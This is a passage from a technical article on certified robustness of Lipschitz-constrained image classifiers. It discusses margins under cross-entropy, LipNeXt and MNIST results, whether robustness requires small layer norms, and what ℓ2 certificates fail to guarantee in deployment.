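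Cross-entropy can hide this ability because the loss depends on the size of the margin. With two classes and a margin of 0.1, a correct prediction has a loss of 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a random guess. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.01 first reduces the loss to about 0.00005. A low temperature therefore rewards correct predictions even when their margins are small, while training with a high temperature lowers accuracy on some images to obtain larger margins on others.

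LipNeXt's ImageNet results fit this account. Networks with the same architecture reached 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for a radius of 36/255 but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1, and the difference comes from the training settings. Accuracy also depends on capacity, not only on the loss. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues quadrupled LipNeXt's width, which raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The narrow network lacked capacity that a 1-Lipschitz network can have. The scaling argument shows that suitable functions exist, but not that a given architecture can represent them or that gradient descent will find them.

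Kuang and colleagues compare two MNIST networks with the same prescribed Lipschitz bound. One uses ReLU and enforces the bound through a semidefinite condition, while the other uses the absolute value and limits the norm of each layer. The second was more accurate, at 98.46% against 97.78%. They conclude that the semidefinite condition is more restrictive, but the networks also differ in activation, so the accuracy gap may equally be due to ReLU.

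Some conflict between accuracy and certified radius is unavoidable. If two images from different classes are a distance d apart and the network classifies both correctly, their certified radii cannot add up to more than d. At a radius of 36/255, this limit only matters for pairs less than 0.28 apart.

### Whether robustness requires small norms

In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2021), Liang and Huang measured the layer norms of convolutional networks from three adversarial training methods. The norms were comparable to or larger than those of the networks' less robust counterparts. Methods that reduced the norms, such as weight decay and singular value clipping, improved accuracy on ordinary test images but slightly reduced robustness. They also proved, under what they call a mild assumption, that a robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz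 constant.

An example with one input shows how this is possible. Let a classifier choose between two classes by the sign of

s(x) = x + 0.5 sin(1000x),

and suppose that all the data lie at x ≥ 1 or x ≤ −1. The sine term never exceeds 0.5 in size, so the sign can change only between −0.5 and 0.5. Every data point is therefore at least 0.5 from the decision boundary. But the slope of s reaches 501, and the certificate at x = 1 is only 1.41/501 ≈ 0.003. Replacing 1000 with a larger number makes the constant as large as one likes without bringing the boundary any closer.

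This is consistent with the certificate, because a large margin relative to L is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. The score x has the same sign as s at all the data points, a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a certificate of 1 at x = 1. A robust classifier with a huge Lipschitz constant thus has an equivalent that is easy to certify, but that equivalent still has to be found.

Measured layer norms are even weaker evidence than the Lipschitz constant, because their product can be far larger than that constant. If batch normalisation follows a convolution, multiplying the convolution's weights by ten makes that layer's norm ten times larger but leaves the output essentially unchanged once the batch statistics have adjusted.

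The results on norm reduction are harder to reconcile. The product penalty of Kuang and colleagues cut the error under attack at a radius of 1/2 from 13.04% to 4.90%, and even the Frobenius penalty reduced it to 7.49%. They used small, fully connected networks on digit data, whereas Liang and Huang studied convolutional networks. Lower norms help only if the margins do not shrink in the same proportion, which can vary between settings. Small norms are therefore not necessary for robustness, and reducing them does not reliably produce it. However, when the margins are modest, a useful certificate from the product bound still requires small norms.

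### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same within the certified radius, but the prediction may be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, which researchers can identify because they know the labels of the test images. Those labels are not available in deployment, where a classifier with a clean accuracy of 92.7% gets about 7 in 100 comparable images wrong. The certificate would also be misleading if a change within the radius altered what the image shows, because the classifier would still give the old label.

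Changes that look small to a person can lie far outside the chosen norm ball. Take a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall on a black background and move it one pixel to the right. One column of 20 pixels turns black and another turns white, so the ℓ2 length of the change is √40 ≈ 6.3, about 45 times the radius of 36/255. The classifier may well recognise the moved stroke, but an ℓ2 certificate with that radius does not guarantee that it will. Rotations and changes of lighting raise the same problem.

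Certificates for benchmark images also apply to the stored pixel array, whereas a deployed system may receive a larger photograph and resize, compress or standardise it first. If an attacker can alter the photograph, the certified radius has to account for each of these steps. If any step rounds its output, the product bound gives no certificate for the photograph, and the network's certificate is valid only for the network's own input, even if all its layers are orthogonal.
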